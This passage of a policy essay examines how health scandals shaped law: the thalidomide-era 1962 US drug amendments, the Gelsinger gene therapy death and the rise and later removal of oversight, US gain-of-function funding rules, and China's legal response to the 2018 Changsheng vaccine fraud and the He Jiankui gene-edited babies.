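Congress was then considering a drug bill aimed at prices. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had opened hearings on drug prices in December 1959. The first hearings covered steroid hormones, which rival companies sold at identical prices far above the cost of making them. His bill of April 1961 would have made companies license their patents to competitors after three years, in return for a royalty. It would also have required proof that a drug worked. Kefauver saw this as a price question too, because companies could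 charge a great deal for a new medicine that was no better than an old one. By July 1962 his colleagues on the Judiciary Committee had removed the patent provisions, and he had publicly complained that they were gutting the bill.

On July 15, 1962, the Washington Post ran a front-page story by Morton Mintz about Kelsey, the official who had kept thalidomide off the American market. Kefauver's staff had pointed Mintz to the story. The drug had been withdrawn in Europe eight months earlier, but most Americans had heard nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist who had investigated the births in Germany, had warned a House committee in May but drew little attention. After the article appeared, President Kennedy asked for a stronger bill, and the Senate passed one unanimously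 in August. He signed it on October 10, 87 days after the article, ten and a half months after the German withdrawal and just over five years after the drug first went on sale.

Clarke suggests that nobody might have proposed the 1962 law without Kelsey and two congressmen. In fact, Kefauver had proposed much of it more than a year before Americans knew her name, though what remained of his bill might well have failed without thalidomide. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal from the policy stream met a problem it had not been written to solve. The patent provisions, which would have reduced company profits, stayed out of the law, and the story of the injured babies gave nobody a reason to restore them.

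Comparison with Europe shows how much time the existing bill saved. West Germany and Britain had many more victims and far more reason to hurry, but they took longer to reform their drug laws. Britain set up a voluntary review system in 1963 but did not pass its Medicines Act until 1968, almost seven years after the withdrawal. West Germany tightened its drug law in 1964 but did not replace it until 1976.

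| | Elixir sulfanilamide | Thalidomide |
|---|---|---|
| First bill | June 1933 | April 1961 |
| Harm begins | September 1937 | After sales began in West Germany in 1957 |
| Wide public disclosure in the United States | October 1937 | July 1962 |
| Law signed | June 25, 1938 | October 10, 1962 |
| Disclosure to law | 8½ months | Just under 3 months |
| First bill to law | 60 months | 18 months |

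### Was the 1962 law misdirected?

The 1962 amendments, named for Kefauver and Representative Oren Harris, are best known for requiring companies to show that a new drug is effective as well as safe. Critics object that this requirement had nothing to do with birth defects. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so it could have passed such a test, and the FDA already had the power to refuse unsafe drugs, which Kelsey had just used. On this view, Congress used a safety disaster in Europe to pass what was left of a US bill on drug prices.

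The defence of the requirement, whatever its origin, is that an ineffective drug can kill a patient who takes it instead of an effective one. Cavers's example was Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that its maker sold to diabetics. It was harmless in itself, but anyone who took it in place of insulin would die. The government prosecuted the maker under the old law and lost. After 1962 the FDA also had to review the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had found about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Global Health NOW credits the demand for "adequate and well controlled" studies with a sharp increase in the number of clinical trials.

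Kefauver plainly took advantage of the moment. *FDA Marks Half Century of Regulation*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, describes legislators, and Kefauver in particular, as seeing an opportunity. That explains the form the law took, but it is little evidence of whether the law was good.

Both sides of this argument focus on effectiveness and tend to overlook the less famous provisions, some of which did respond to thalidomide. A company now had to report its animal tests to the FDA before it gave an experimental drug to patients, and doctors generally had to get those patients' consent. A company also needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a drug, whereas before it could start selling if the agency missed a deadline. Once a drug was on sale, the company had to report serious side effects. These rules restricted the kind of distribution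 through which thalidomide had reached 20,000 Americans. But the law did not specifically require tests on pregnant animals, the most direct response to the injuries, and the FDA did not issue guidelines on such tests until 1966.

The requirement to prove effectiveness was therefore a useful reform but a poorly targeted response to thalidomide. The rules on trials addressed that disaster more directly. The law did almost nothing about the price of medicines, which was Kefauver's original complaint.

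The 1938 Act, with the 1962 amendments, is still the basis of American drug regulation, and the FDA still enforces it. Melnick (2011), in *Power to the People or to the Professionals*, a review of two books on regulation, attributes much of the agency's strength to its ties with like-minded specialists in universities and in the companies it regulates. These specialists cared about the agency's standards long after the public had forgotten the disasters.

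### The dispute over slower drugs

The main later criticism of the 1962 law was that it kept good medicines from patients. In a 1973 study, the University of Chicago economist Sam Peltzman counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs whose active ingredient nobody had sold before. Companies introduced about 42 a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962 and about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman argued that doctors and patients had already been quick to drop useless drugs, so the law mostly held back useful ones. He concluded that it cost consumers more than it saved them.

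The number of new drugs certainly fell, but the cause is disputed. The FDA and others said that researchers had used up the easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s. Critics replied that innovation had fallen much less sharply in other countries, where researchers faced the same scientific limits. That is a good reply but not a decisive one, because thalidomide would have made American companies and officials more cautious even under the old law. A simple count also gives a minor sedative the same weight as a new antibiotic. The law surely caused some of the delay, since trials that prove a drug works take time and money. It is much harder to establish how many valuable drugs patients lost. A Cato Institute essay found no obvious way to decide whether the FDA approves drugs too readily or rejects them too readily, partly because the answer depends on how people value different risks.

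When the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the mistake is also more visible than when it delays a good one. Newspapers can photograph a dangerous drug's victims, but people who die during a delay die of the disease they already had, and their families seldom know that a treatment was waiting. Such a delay rarely becomes a focusing event, so disasters tend to push the rules towards caution. AIDS was an exception, because patients knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for and organised. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and in 1992 the agency adopted a faster approval route for drugs against serious diseases.

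## Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger, and what lasted

The drug disasters that Americans learned of in 1937 and 1962 each led to a new federal law. In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and Congress passed no law in response. The FDA and the NIH instead changed their own procedures, and officials have since removed much of what the agencies added.

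### The Pennsylvania trial

Gelsinger was born with a partial shortage of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), an enzyme the liver needs to clear ammonia from the body. Children who lack it completely usually die in infancy. Gelsinger's form was mild, and a low-protein diet and drugs generally controlled it, although he had fallen into a coma in December 1998. He had nothing to gain medically from the trial, whose purpose was to find a safe dose. He told his father that if he died, his death might at least help doctors save babies.

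According to Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case*, the researchers put a working copy of the OTC gene into an adenovirus, a type of virus that can cause colds, after deleting two viral genes so that it could not multiply. They infused it into the artery that supplies the liver. Successive groups of three or four people got larger doses, up to 300 times the smallest. Gelsinger was the eighteenth participant and the second to get the largest dose, on September 13. About 18 hours later he was jaundiced and confused. His organs failed, and he died on September 17 of an overwhelming immune reaction to the virus, which had spread well beyond his liver.

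The team had first planned to treat newborns dying of the disease. It chose adults instead, partly on the advice of the university's ethicists. Adults could give better consent than the parents of a dying child, and in a dying baby doctors would struggle to tell an injury caused by the treatment from the disease. But adults with a mild illness had much more to lose than dying newborns did.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a public panel that the NIH set up in 1974 to discuss genetic engineering, debated this choice before approving the trial in December 1995 by 12 votes to 1, with four abstentions. Some members also disliked the idea of infusing so much virus directly into the liver's blood supply, and the researchers agreed to put it into the general bloodstream instead. In 1997 the FDA asked the researchers to return to the liver infusion, but nobody told the committee.

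### What the regulators had not heard

After the death, investigators found that Gelsinger should not have received the infusion, because his liver function that day was below the level the trial's rules required. Some earlier participants had suffered liver reactions severe enough that the trial's plan required a halt, but the researchers did not stop or immediately tell the FDA. They were also slow to report that monkeys had died after larger doses of the virus, and they changed the plan several times without telling the agency.

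The university argued that nobody could have foreseen the death. That is plausible for the immune reaction, because the monkeys that died had received about fifteen times Gelsinger's dose for their weight, monkeys on his dose had only minor liver damage, and the other person on his dose had recovered. But the argument does little to excuse the missing reports. If the researchers had followed their own plan, the trial would have been on hold before Gelsinger was treated.

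The consent form warned that the virus might inflame the liver and that a participant could need a transplant. It did not mention the monkeys or the serious reactions in other participants. Gelsinger's father, Paul, defended the doctors for months because he believed the treatment had been working in earlier patients. He learned at a public meeting of the advisory committee in December 1999 that it had never worked in anyone.

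The trial's sponsor, James Wilson, also had a financial interest in it. Wilson ran the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy and had helped found Genovo, a company with rights to market his discoveries. He and his family held 30 per cent of it, the university held 3.2 per cent, and Genovo paid the institute more than $4 million a year. A university committee had reviewed the arrangement in 1995. The draft minutes of one meeting included a question about how the university could avoid liability if a patient died, but the final minutes left it out. The committee let Wilson keep his shares but took away his vote and barred him from the company's scientific advisory board.

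The consent form disclosed in one sentence, without giving amounts, that Wilson, Genovo and the university stood to gain from a successful outcome. Few forms at the time disclosed even that much. Wilson denied that money had influenced any clinical decision. The family sued in September 2000 and settled two months later. As *Legal liabilities in research* notes, the settlement meant that no court decided when an undisclosed conflict of interest makes a researcher liable.

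### What the agencies did

The Washington Post reported Gelsinger's death on September 29, 1999, twelve days after it happened. The NIH and the FDA then reminded gene therapy researchers of their duty to report serious adverse events, meaning deaths and other grave medical problems during a trial, whatever their cause. Nearly 700 reports arrived, and by the NIH's count, researchers had submitted only 39 of 691 on time. Many of the patients had been very ill, so the total is weak evidence of how dangerous the treatments were. But the NIH had not known, for instance, that another centre had stopped a cancer trial in June 1999 after three of its first six participants died. Some researchers had reported problems to the FDA, which kept such reports confidential, but not to the NIH, which discussed them in public.

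In January 2000, after several inspections, the FDA stopped every trial at Wilson's institute. Paul Gelsinger testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on February 2. In March the FDA and the NIH announced that companies and universities running gene therapy trials would have to submit monitoring plans setting out who would check that staff followed the protocol and reported injuries.

In June the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent of both agencies, opened an Office for Human Research Protections to oversee ethics committees and investigate complaints. It replaced an office inside the NIH, which had been policing universities that the NIH funded. In October the NIH changed its funding conditions so that a hospital's biosafety committee could not give final approval to a gene therapy trial until the national advisory committee had finished its review. This was the first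 new binding rule, and it came just over a year after the Post's article. In 2004 the agencies opened GeMCRIS, a public database of gene therapy trials, which also received injury reports.

The case against the researchers took much longer. *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005), in the university's journal Almanac, reprints the Justice Department's announcement of February 9, 2005. The university agreed to pay $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of the investigators worked, agreed to pay $514,622. Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years. Nobody admitted wrongdoing. The government had sued under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding it of money, so its case concerned statements in grant applications, progress reports and submissions to regulators.

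### The bills that failed

When Gelsinger died, Congress already had a bill it could have used as a draft. Senator John Glenn of Ohio had introduced it in January 1997 to protect participants in all research on people, whoever funded it, with criminal penalties. It never got out of committee, and Glenn retired in January 1999, eight months before Gelsinger's death. In May 2000 Donna Shalala, the HHS secretary, asked Congress to let the FDA fine researchers up to $250,000 and institutions up to $1 million. Representative Diana DeGette of Colorado introduced a bill that year to extend the federal protections to all research, and tried again in 2002 with a Republican co-sponsor, James Greenwood. Senator Edward Kennedy, who chaired the health committee, also introduced a version in 2002. None of these bills became law, and DeGette was still reintroducing hers years later.

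The agencies' quick response probably weakened the case for a statute. The FDA could already stop a trial and demand safety reports and proof of consent, largely because of the 1962 amendments. HHS could move an office on its own authority. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer named Ellen Roche died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, the new office suspended nearly all federally funded research on people there. Legislators who doubted the need for a new law could cite that suspension.

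The bills were also poorly matched to Gelsinger's death. Their main purpose was to cover privately funded studies that fell outside both the NIH's conditions and the FDA's rules, but the Pennsylvania trial had NIH money and FDA permission, so it was already subject to both. Its researchers had broken existing rules. Shalala's proposed fines would have addressed that failure more directly than wider coverage, but they never became law either. The agencies' measures on reporting, monitoring and inspection fit the case better than the bills did. They were weaker on researchers' financial interests, which HHS addressed only in guidance issued in 2004.

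### What survives

An agency can issue a notice to remove oversight that it added by notice. The advisory committee had lost its power to approve trials in 1997 and could only advise after that, though the scandal gave it a few more years of influence. In 2014 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that the NIH had asked for advice, recommended that the committee review only exceptional trials. According to the NIH, the institute found the committee valuable but thought its level of scrutiny of individual trials "no longer justifiable". The NIH adopted that limit in 2016. *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (NIH, 2018) proposed ending the reviews altogether, and the agency did so on April 26, 2019 (NIH, 2019). Researchers stopped sending trial plans and routine injury reports to the NIH, and the agency stopped updating GeMCRIS.

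The NIH had a good argument. Researchers were reporting the same things to the FDA, no other kind of clinical research had such double oversight, and very few trials had met the test for a special review since 2016. Some of the 43 commenters disagreed, saying that gene editing had brought new unknowns. One of them suggested that the committee might have reviewed more trials if the rules had let it choose. The NIH replied that the evidence no longer justified unique treatment for gene therapy.

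The NIH was probably right about safety, since the FDA still gets the reports and can still stop a trial. But oversight has become less open. Before 1999 anyone could learn that members of a federal committee had doubts about the Pennsylvania trial, whereas the FDA keeps its discussions with a company largely confidential. Those public doubts did not prevent Gelsinger's death, though. The reporting rule lasted nearly two decades and ended after an outside review and a public consultation, a much better record than that of FEMA's Project Impact, which closed after four years.

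The 2025 cuts had no such preparation. The NIH had renamed its committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) and asked it to advise on new biotechnology in general. According to a news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, its members received emails in May 2025 saying that it would close, and they understood that their September meeting would be the last. *Trump 2.0’s Health Policy Playbook*, by the advocacy group Public Citizen, lists NExTRAC among 75 HHS advisory committees terminated that year. Yet the committee's official NIH page, *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)*, shows a new charter filed on September 24, 2025, five days before the meeting date in NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025). The committee may therefore still formally exist.

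The Office for Human Research Protections still exists. Its page, which HHS last reviewed in June 2026, shows a director's office and three divisions, one of which still investigates complaints. But HHS closed the office's expert advisory committee on March 31, 2025, according to its *SACHRP Committee* page, and dismissed the director, Molly Klote, that July after six months in the post. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) describes her dismissal as part of a purge of employees across the government.

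Local review of gene therapy trials may shrink next. At institutions covered by the NIH's rules, a biosafety committee must now approve every such trial. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would replace those rules six months after the agency publishes a final version. The new policy would cover all biological hazards, including natural germs and toxins. But committees would have to approve clinical trials only of riskier products, such as those that can multiply, spread from the patient or insert themselves into the patient's DNA, according to NIH's (2026) comparison of the old and new rules.

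The most durable protections, the FDA's powers to refuse or halt a trial, come from a statute and are older than the scandal. Some changes at the university also lasted for years. The office that serves its ethics committees grew from 5 full-time employees to 23 by 2005, and a 2003 policy barred researchers from holding significant shares in a company whose treatment they were testing, unless a committee found compelling reasons for an exception.

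### Gene therapy's slump and return

Gene therapy did badly in the years after Gelsinger's death, but the death was not the only cause, because the field was already in difficulty. A review for the NIH in 1995 had found serious problems with every available way of delivering genes. In February 2000, 89 per cent of the 372 trials registered with the agency were still early safety studies. Worldwide, the number of new trials fell from nearly 120 in 1999 to about 85 in 2003, according to the *Journal of Gene Medicine*'s count, but it was back near its old level by 2006.

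Biotechnology shares also crashed from March 2000, along with the rest of the technology market. Some investors stayed with gene therapy. That August a Seattle company agreed to buy Genovo, in a deal that gave Wilson shares then worth about $13.5 million, though they later lost much of their value. Then, in France, children who had received gene therapy for a severe immune deficiency developed a disease like leukaemia. In January 2003 the FDA halted American trials that used similar viruses in blood stem cells, and it eased the halt in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. *CRISPR Gene Therapy* reports an eventual five cases of leukaemia in these immune-deficiency trials, one of them fatal. The viruses had inserted the new gene next to a gene that can cause cancer, which better reporting would not have prevented.

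The recovery came mainly from better vectors. In December 2017 the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, Luxturna, which treats a form of blindness. In 2019 it approved Zolgensma, for a fatal muscle-wasting disease of infants. Both use adeno-associated viruses, which are different from the adenovirus in the Pennsylvania trial and usually provoke a milder immune reaction. Wilson's laboratory discovered the virus used in Zolgensma. He had been out of human trials since January 2000 and said in 2005 that he had spent the intervening years on new vectors. The scandal may have pushed a leading researcher towards the work the field most needed, though he might have done it anyway, since the old vectors' weaknesses were obvious.

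### A funding rule that kept changing

Rules on dangerous pathogens have been far less stable than those on gene therapy. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that staff in Atlanta had handled live anthrax that colleagues believed they had killed. Weeks later, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus, and the CDC admitted that a laboratory had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird flu virus. Nobody fell ill, but in October the White House paused federal funding for gain-of-function experiments, which give a germ new abilities, if they might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

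The pause on gain-of-function experiments came about four months after the accidents and did not address their cause, which was careless handling and storage. None of the accidents involved such an experiment. The pause grew out of an older dispute that began in 2011, when two teams made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Critics of such work, including the Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, published a joint call for limits in July 2014, while the accidents were in the news. They reasonably argued that if the best-equipped laboratories made mistakes like these, one of them could one day release a virus that had been made more contagious, and the pause did address that larger risk.

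The pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted three years. The NIH lifted it in December 2017, and an HHS panel began to review the riskiest proposals instead, though it reviewed only a handful. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy in 2024, due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it did, President Trump signed an executive order that halted funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. By then the argument was mostly about Covid-19 and the suspicion that it had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, and had little to do with the accidents of 2014.

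The replacement came in July 2026, more than a year after the order. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that it was due to take effect in mid-November. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the dispute over the policy, gives the details. Where earlier rules called for extra review, the government now refuses to fund seven kinds of work, including experiments that could help a germ to spread or evade the immune system. It also bans funding for "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. A new government board will assess other doubtful proposals, and researchers who break the rules can lose their federal money and be barred from new grants for up to five years.

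Some scientists who had wanted stricter rules are unhappy with these. Lipsitch, now at Stanford, says the wording is so uncertain that the policy could be too loose or too strict. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the bans will make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

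The policy applies only to research with federal support. A group of officials will consider what to do about private laboratories, but binding rules for them would need an act of Congress.

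## China after the 2018 vaccine and gene-edited baby scandals

China's legislature rarely blocks a rule that the Communist Party's leaders want, whereas the US Congress often held up rules that American officials wanted after a scandal. In 2018, two scandals within five months gave China's leaders reason to want several new rules. In July the public learned that a vaccine maker had forged its production records, and in November a scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. The vaccine scandal led to a new law in less than a year. The gene-editing scandal led to a prison sentence, a clause in the Civil Code and a new criminal offense in about two years. But the general rule on experimental treatments, which the health ministry had drafted within three months, took effect only in May 2026.

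### Forged records at a vaccine maker

On July 15, 2018, the national drug regulator announced that Changchun Changsheng, a large manufacturer in the north-eastern province of Jilin, had forged records for its rabies vaccine. *China's practical wisdom*, a study of the company's bankruptcy, describes the fraud. From 2014 the company blended batches of stock solution and invented batch numbers for the mixture. From 2016 it changed the batch numbers or production dates of 184 batches, which in effect extended their expiry dates. In the spring of 2018 it made nine batches from expired stock. It then destroyed the original records and replaced memory cards in its surveillance cameras.

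Many parents worried more about another of the company's products. Regulators had found in November 2017 that its vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough was too weak, but the news spread widely only in July 2018. *Assessing the impact of the 2018 Changchun Changsheng vaccine incident* (Hou, Lai and colleagues, 2023) reports that children had received 247,359 substandard doses by then. The regulator said the doses were safe but not fully effective, and officials reported no deaths from them. Claims that they were poisonous still spread online. Hou and colleagues checked the vaccination records of 5,294 children in ten provinces and found that the share of doses of this vaccine that were more than three months late rose from 7.2 to 11.8 per cent after the scandal.

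At a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping on August 16, the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making body, removed a vice-governor of Jilin, told the mayor of Changchun and a former head of the drug regulator to resign, and announced that 35 lower-ranking officials would be held accountable. According to Xinhua's *CPC leaders hear reports on defective vaccine investigation* (2018), it also promised better laws, a system for tracing products and lifelong bans for offenders. In October the regulator revoked the company's licence and imposed a penalty of more than 9.1 billion yuan, about $1.3 billion. Caixin's *Chinese Vaccine-Maker Fined $1.3 Billion After Scandal* (2018) cites an official who said it was the heaviest administrative penalty on record.

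The National Health Commission's *Vaccine maker Changsheng fined 9.1 billion yuan in safety scandal* (2018) reports that the government also offered 650,000 yuan to the family of anyone who had died because of the rabies vaccine. This seems inconsistent with the official statement, carried that week in DW's *China punishes vaccine maker* (2018), that the product had never reached the market. The statement may have referred only to the batches that inspectors stopped in July.

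According to NPC Observer's *Vaccine Administration Law*, the State Council published a draft of the law on November 11, 2018, less than four months after the regulator's announcement. The legislature's Standing Committee discussed it at three sessions and passed it on June 29, 2019, by 170 votes to none with one abstention. It took effect on December 1. Passage took eleven and a half months from the disclosure, three months longer than in the American elixir case. But by 1937 Congress had already spent four years on a drug bill, whereas the vaccine law wasn't on the Chinese legislature's five-year plan. The scandal therefore probably created the vaccine law, while the elixir deaths mainly added to a bill already in progress and sped it up.

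China had an earlier vaccine scandal in 2016, when police in Shandong province exposed a trade in vaccines that dealers had not kept properly refrigerated. The State Council changed the rules on distribution within weeks, but the change did not address fraud inside factories. Until 2019 the rules on vaccines were scattered across the drug law, the infectious disease law and lesser regulations, as the Library of Congress' *China: Vaccine Law Passed* (2019) explains.

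The new law puts them in one place and adds much heavier penalties. A company that sells fake vaccines or forges production records must pay a fine of 15 to 50 times the value of the goods. The law counts that value as at least 500,000 yuan, so the smallest possible fine is 7.5 million yuan. The managers responsible lose their pay for the period of the violation and are banned from the industry for life, and police can detain them for 5 to 15 days. If the conduct is also a crime, courts must choose a heavier sentence within the usual range.

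Poor supervision was probably a bigger problem than low fines, since the regulator had just imposed 9.1 billion yuan in penalties under the old law. The Party leadership itself had blamed local officials for neglecting their duty. The new law addresses this directly by requiring manufacturers to record production and testing data electronically and provinces to station inspectors at manufacturing sites. It also requires regulators to reward employees who report serious violations.

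Another provision could make the next scandal harder to discover. Article 76 of the *Vaccine Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), in China Daily's English text, allows only the authorities to release information about major vaccine safety accidents. A journalist or parent who publishes first may be breaking the law, even if the authorities are slow to release the information.

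### He Jiankui and the rules he broke

On November 26, 2018, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls. Two days later he defended the work at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. He had used CRISPR to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but doctors already had safe ways to keep a father from infecting his child. The twins therefore faced the risk of editing mistakes for very little benefit.

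Chinese authorities immediately said that the experiment, as the media had reported it, "blatantly violated" the country's laws and regulations. It did break the rules, but the penalties were small or nonexistent. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* describes these rules. Ethics guidelines from 2003 allowed scientists to edit human embryos for research and keep them for up to 14 days. They forbade implanting those embryos in a person, but contained no penalties. Rules from 2001 on assisted reproduction, which includes fertilising eggs in a laboratory, allowed only approved hospitals to do such work, and technical standards banned genetic manipulation of embryos for reproduction. A hospital that broke the 2001 rules faced a fine of at most 30,000 yuan, about $4,300.

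The fine was small because the health ministry had written the rules, and the State Council had told ministries in 1996 not to set fines above 30,000 yuan in their own rules. The 2001 rules mentioned prosecution, but the legislature had never clearly made it a crime to create gene-edited babies.

A provincial inquiry reported in January 2019 that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and raised his own money to avoid supervision. *Is Chinese Bioethics Ready to Move Forward from the CRISPR Baby Scandal?*, an essay for the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, explains why this worked. It was written by the sociologist Joy Zhang and the bioethicist Ruipeng Lei, who advised the government on later rules. The government had encouraged academics to work with industry and start companies without building ethics oversight for private ventures. Supervision was also fragmented across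 the university where he had a post, the city agency that funded him and at least two partner hospitals. None of them had to know what the others were doing, and some understood research ethics much better than others. His consent form resembled a business contract that protected the researchers from liability and did little to inform the couples.

### What followed, and what was already under way

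Several new rules followed the announcement, but the scandal did not cause all of them.

| Date | Measure | Legal force | Under way before the scandal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Draft rules on new biomedical technologies | None | Possibly |
| June 2019 | Regulation on human genetic resources | State Council regulation | Yes |
| December 2019 | He Jiankui's sentence | Court judgment in one case | No |
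| May 2020 | Civil Code, Article 1009 | Law | The code, but not this clause |
| October 2020 | Biosecurity Law | Law | Yes |
| December 2020 | New offence in the Criminal Law | Law | No |
| February 2023 | Ethics-review measures | Notice from four departments | No |
| September 2025, in force May 2026 | Regulation on new biomedical technologies | State Council regulation | Grew out of the 2019 draft |

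In February 2019, three months after He Jiankui's announcement, China's health ministry, the National Health Commission, published draft rules that would require hospitals to get government approval before testing any new biomedical technology on people. Provincial officials would decide on low- and medium-risk studies, and the commission would decide on high-risk ones, including all gene editing. In its note on the draft, the commission admitted that existing penalties were too weak to deter anyone. The note does not mention He Jiankui, and it describes field research, comparisons with foreign rules and repeated redrafting. That is a lot of work for three months, so some of it may have begun before the scandal. BioWorld's *Chinese regulators issue new rules after CRISPR scandal wake-up call* nevertheless presented the draft as a response to the scandal, and the timing supports that.

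The regulation on human genetic resources took effect on July 1, 2019, a month after the premier signed it. It controls who may collect, store, use or send abroad human genetic material, such as blood samples, and bars foreign organisations from collecting it in China. It replaced interim rules from 1998, and in the official Q&A on the regulation, officials gave illegal exports as a reason for the change. Liu and Zhao (2019) report in *China issues guidelines on genetic resource management* that a vice-minister called the material a strategic resource. The regulation has legal force, but it is about national control of samples and data and would not have stopped anyone from implanting an edited embryo.

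On December 30, 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan for illegal medical practice, an old offence that applies to people who treat patients without a medical licence. The court convicted two colleagues with him. In the Hastings Center's *From Gene-Edited Embryos to Covid*, Yuting Zhu and Jonathan Moreno ask what would have happened if He Jiankui had been a licensed doctor. Prosecutors would then have needed to charge him with malpractice, which requires a patient's death or grave harm, and any harm from the editing might not appear for many years.

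The gene-edited baby scandal very probably produced Article 1009 of China's Civil Code. The Party had ordered work on the code in 2014, but the drafters added the clause that became Article 1009 in April 2019, after the scandal. The National People's Congress passed the code in May 2020. Under the article, anyone who does medical or research work on human genes or embryos must obey the law and state rules, and must not endanger health, violate ethics or harm the public interest. The article ranks above anything a ministry can issue, but it sets no penalty and mostly refers researchers to other rules.

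The legislature had already put the Biosecurity Law on its five-year plan in September 2018, two months before He Jiankui's announcement, and it discussed a first draft in October 2019. In February 2020, after Covid-19 broke out, Xi called for faster work on the law, and the Standing Committee passed it that October. Most of it concerns epidemics, laboratories and other biological threats. Its articles on biotechnology require clinical research on new technologies to pass ethics review and take place in a suitable hospital. People and institutions that carry out prohibited biotechnology work can be fined up to 10 million yuan, over three hundred times the old maximum, or more if the illegal gains are large. The people responsible can also be banned for life from that type of work.

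In December 2020, two years and one month after the announcement, the Standing Committee added an offence to Article 336 of the Criminal Law. Anyone who implants a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal can go to prison for up to three years if the circumstances are serious, and for three to seven years if they are especially serious. The offence applies to licensed doctors too, which closes much of the gap that worried Zhu and Moreno. The lower range stops at three years, the sentence He Jiankui had received, so the main gain was certainty. The same amendment made it a crime to fabricate drug production or testing records, as Changsheng had done, if the result could seriously endanger health.

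The health commission also began to rewrite its 2016 rules on ethics review within a couple of months of the scandal, but it took until February 2023 to finish. Four departments issued the new measures with the State Council's consent, extending coverage beyond medical institutions to universities and research institutes. The measures apply to work on embryos, tissue and health data, list what a consent form must contain, oblige institutions to fund their ethics committees, and forbid a researcher to use one hospital's ethics approval for work at another. But the departments issued them as a notice, which cannot create penalties, so officials who want to punish a violation have to rely on other laws.

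### The regulation in force since May 2026

The broadest rule is the State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Clinical Research on and Clinical Translational Application* (2025), or Order 818. It covers techniques that act on human cells or molecules and that doctors in China do not yet use in ordinary care. Trials to develop a drug or device remain under the drug laws. The Central Military Commission oversees military hospitals and uses the regulation as a model.

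Before anyone tests such a technique on people, laboratory and animal studies must have shown that it is safe and effective. Only hospitals in the top grade of China's ranking system may run a study, and a senior doctor whose main post is at that hospital must lead it. The hospital may not charge participants. If a participant has a severe adverse reaction, the hospital must stop the study while its ethics committee decides whether it can continue, and must report to the health commission within five working days. The hospital must keep its records for 30 years, or permanently if the research involves participants' offspring. Research on state-banned technologies, including the implantation of edited embryos, remains illegal.

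The most important change from the 2019 draft is that Order 818 does not require government approval before a study begins. A later version of the draft, circulating by September 2019, still did. Under the order, the hospital's own academic and ethics committees approve the study, and the hospital then has five working days to file it with the health commission but need not wait for a reply. The commission has experts evaluate the studies on file. It can suspend or change a study that they find risky, and must end one that poses major technical or ethical risks. But the regulation sets no deadline for the evaluation, so patients may receive the treatment before it happens.

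Approval now comes later, when a hospital or company wants to offer the technique as ordinary paid care. The commission must send the application to experts within five working days and decide within fifteen working days of receiving their opinion. Xu Anlong and Liu Yu, scholars at Sun Yat-sen University, praise this as a process of at most 20 working days in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *China's New Biomedical Regulation Changes the Game* (2025). That figure excludes the experts' review, for which the regulation sets no time limit.

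The State Council raised the fines when it dropped prior approval. Under the February 2019 draft, a hospital that ran a study without permission would have paid 50,000 to 100,000 yuan. Under Order 818, a hospital that skips ethics review pays 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or five to ten times its illegal gains if these reach 1 million. For a banned technology, the fine is 1 million to 10 million yuan, or ten to twenty times the gains, and the people responsible are barred from such research for ten years to life. The Biosecurity Law already allowed the same maximum fine and lifetime ban.

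He Jiankui would find it harder to repeat his experiment under these rules. He would need a top-grade hospital and a senior doctor in charge, and the hospital would have to send the study plan to officials who can stop it. In 2018 he entered his study in a national database, but no authority reviewed the entry. The new system will do better only if the commission reads the filings quickly and carefully, and the deaths that came to light in 2026 have made it urgent to find out whether it does.

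### Fast laws and a slow regulation

China's leaders had strong reasons to act on both scandals. The vaccine case threatened their standing with parents across the country. It followed what an Associated Press report, *meadowlakeNOW's Chinese vice governor, mayor fired over vaccine scandal* (2018), called a string of scandals over unsafe products. Within a month of the regulator's announcement, the Party's top body had promised new legislation, and the ministries knew what they had to deliver. He Jiankui embarrassed China in front of foreign scientists and reporters at a summit. Zhang and Lei write that people in China saw him and his research as a national disgrace.

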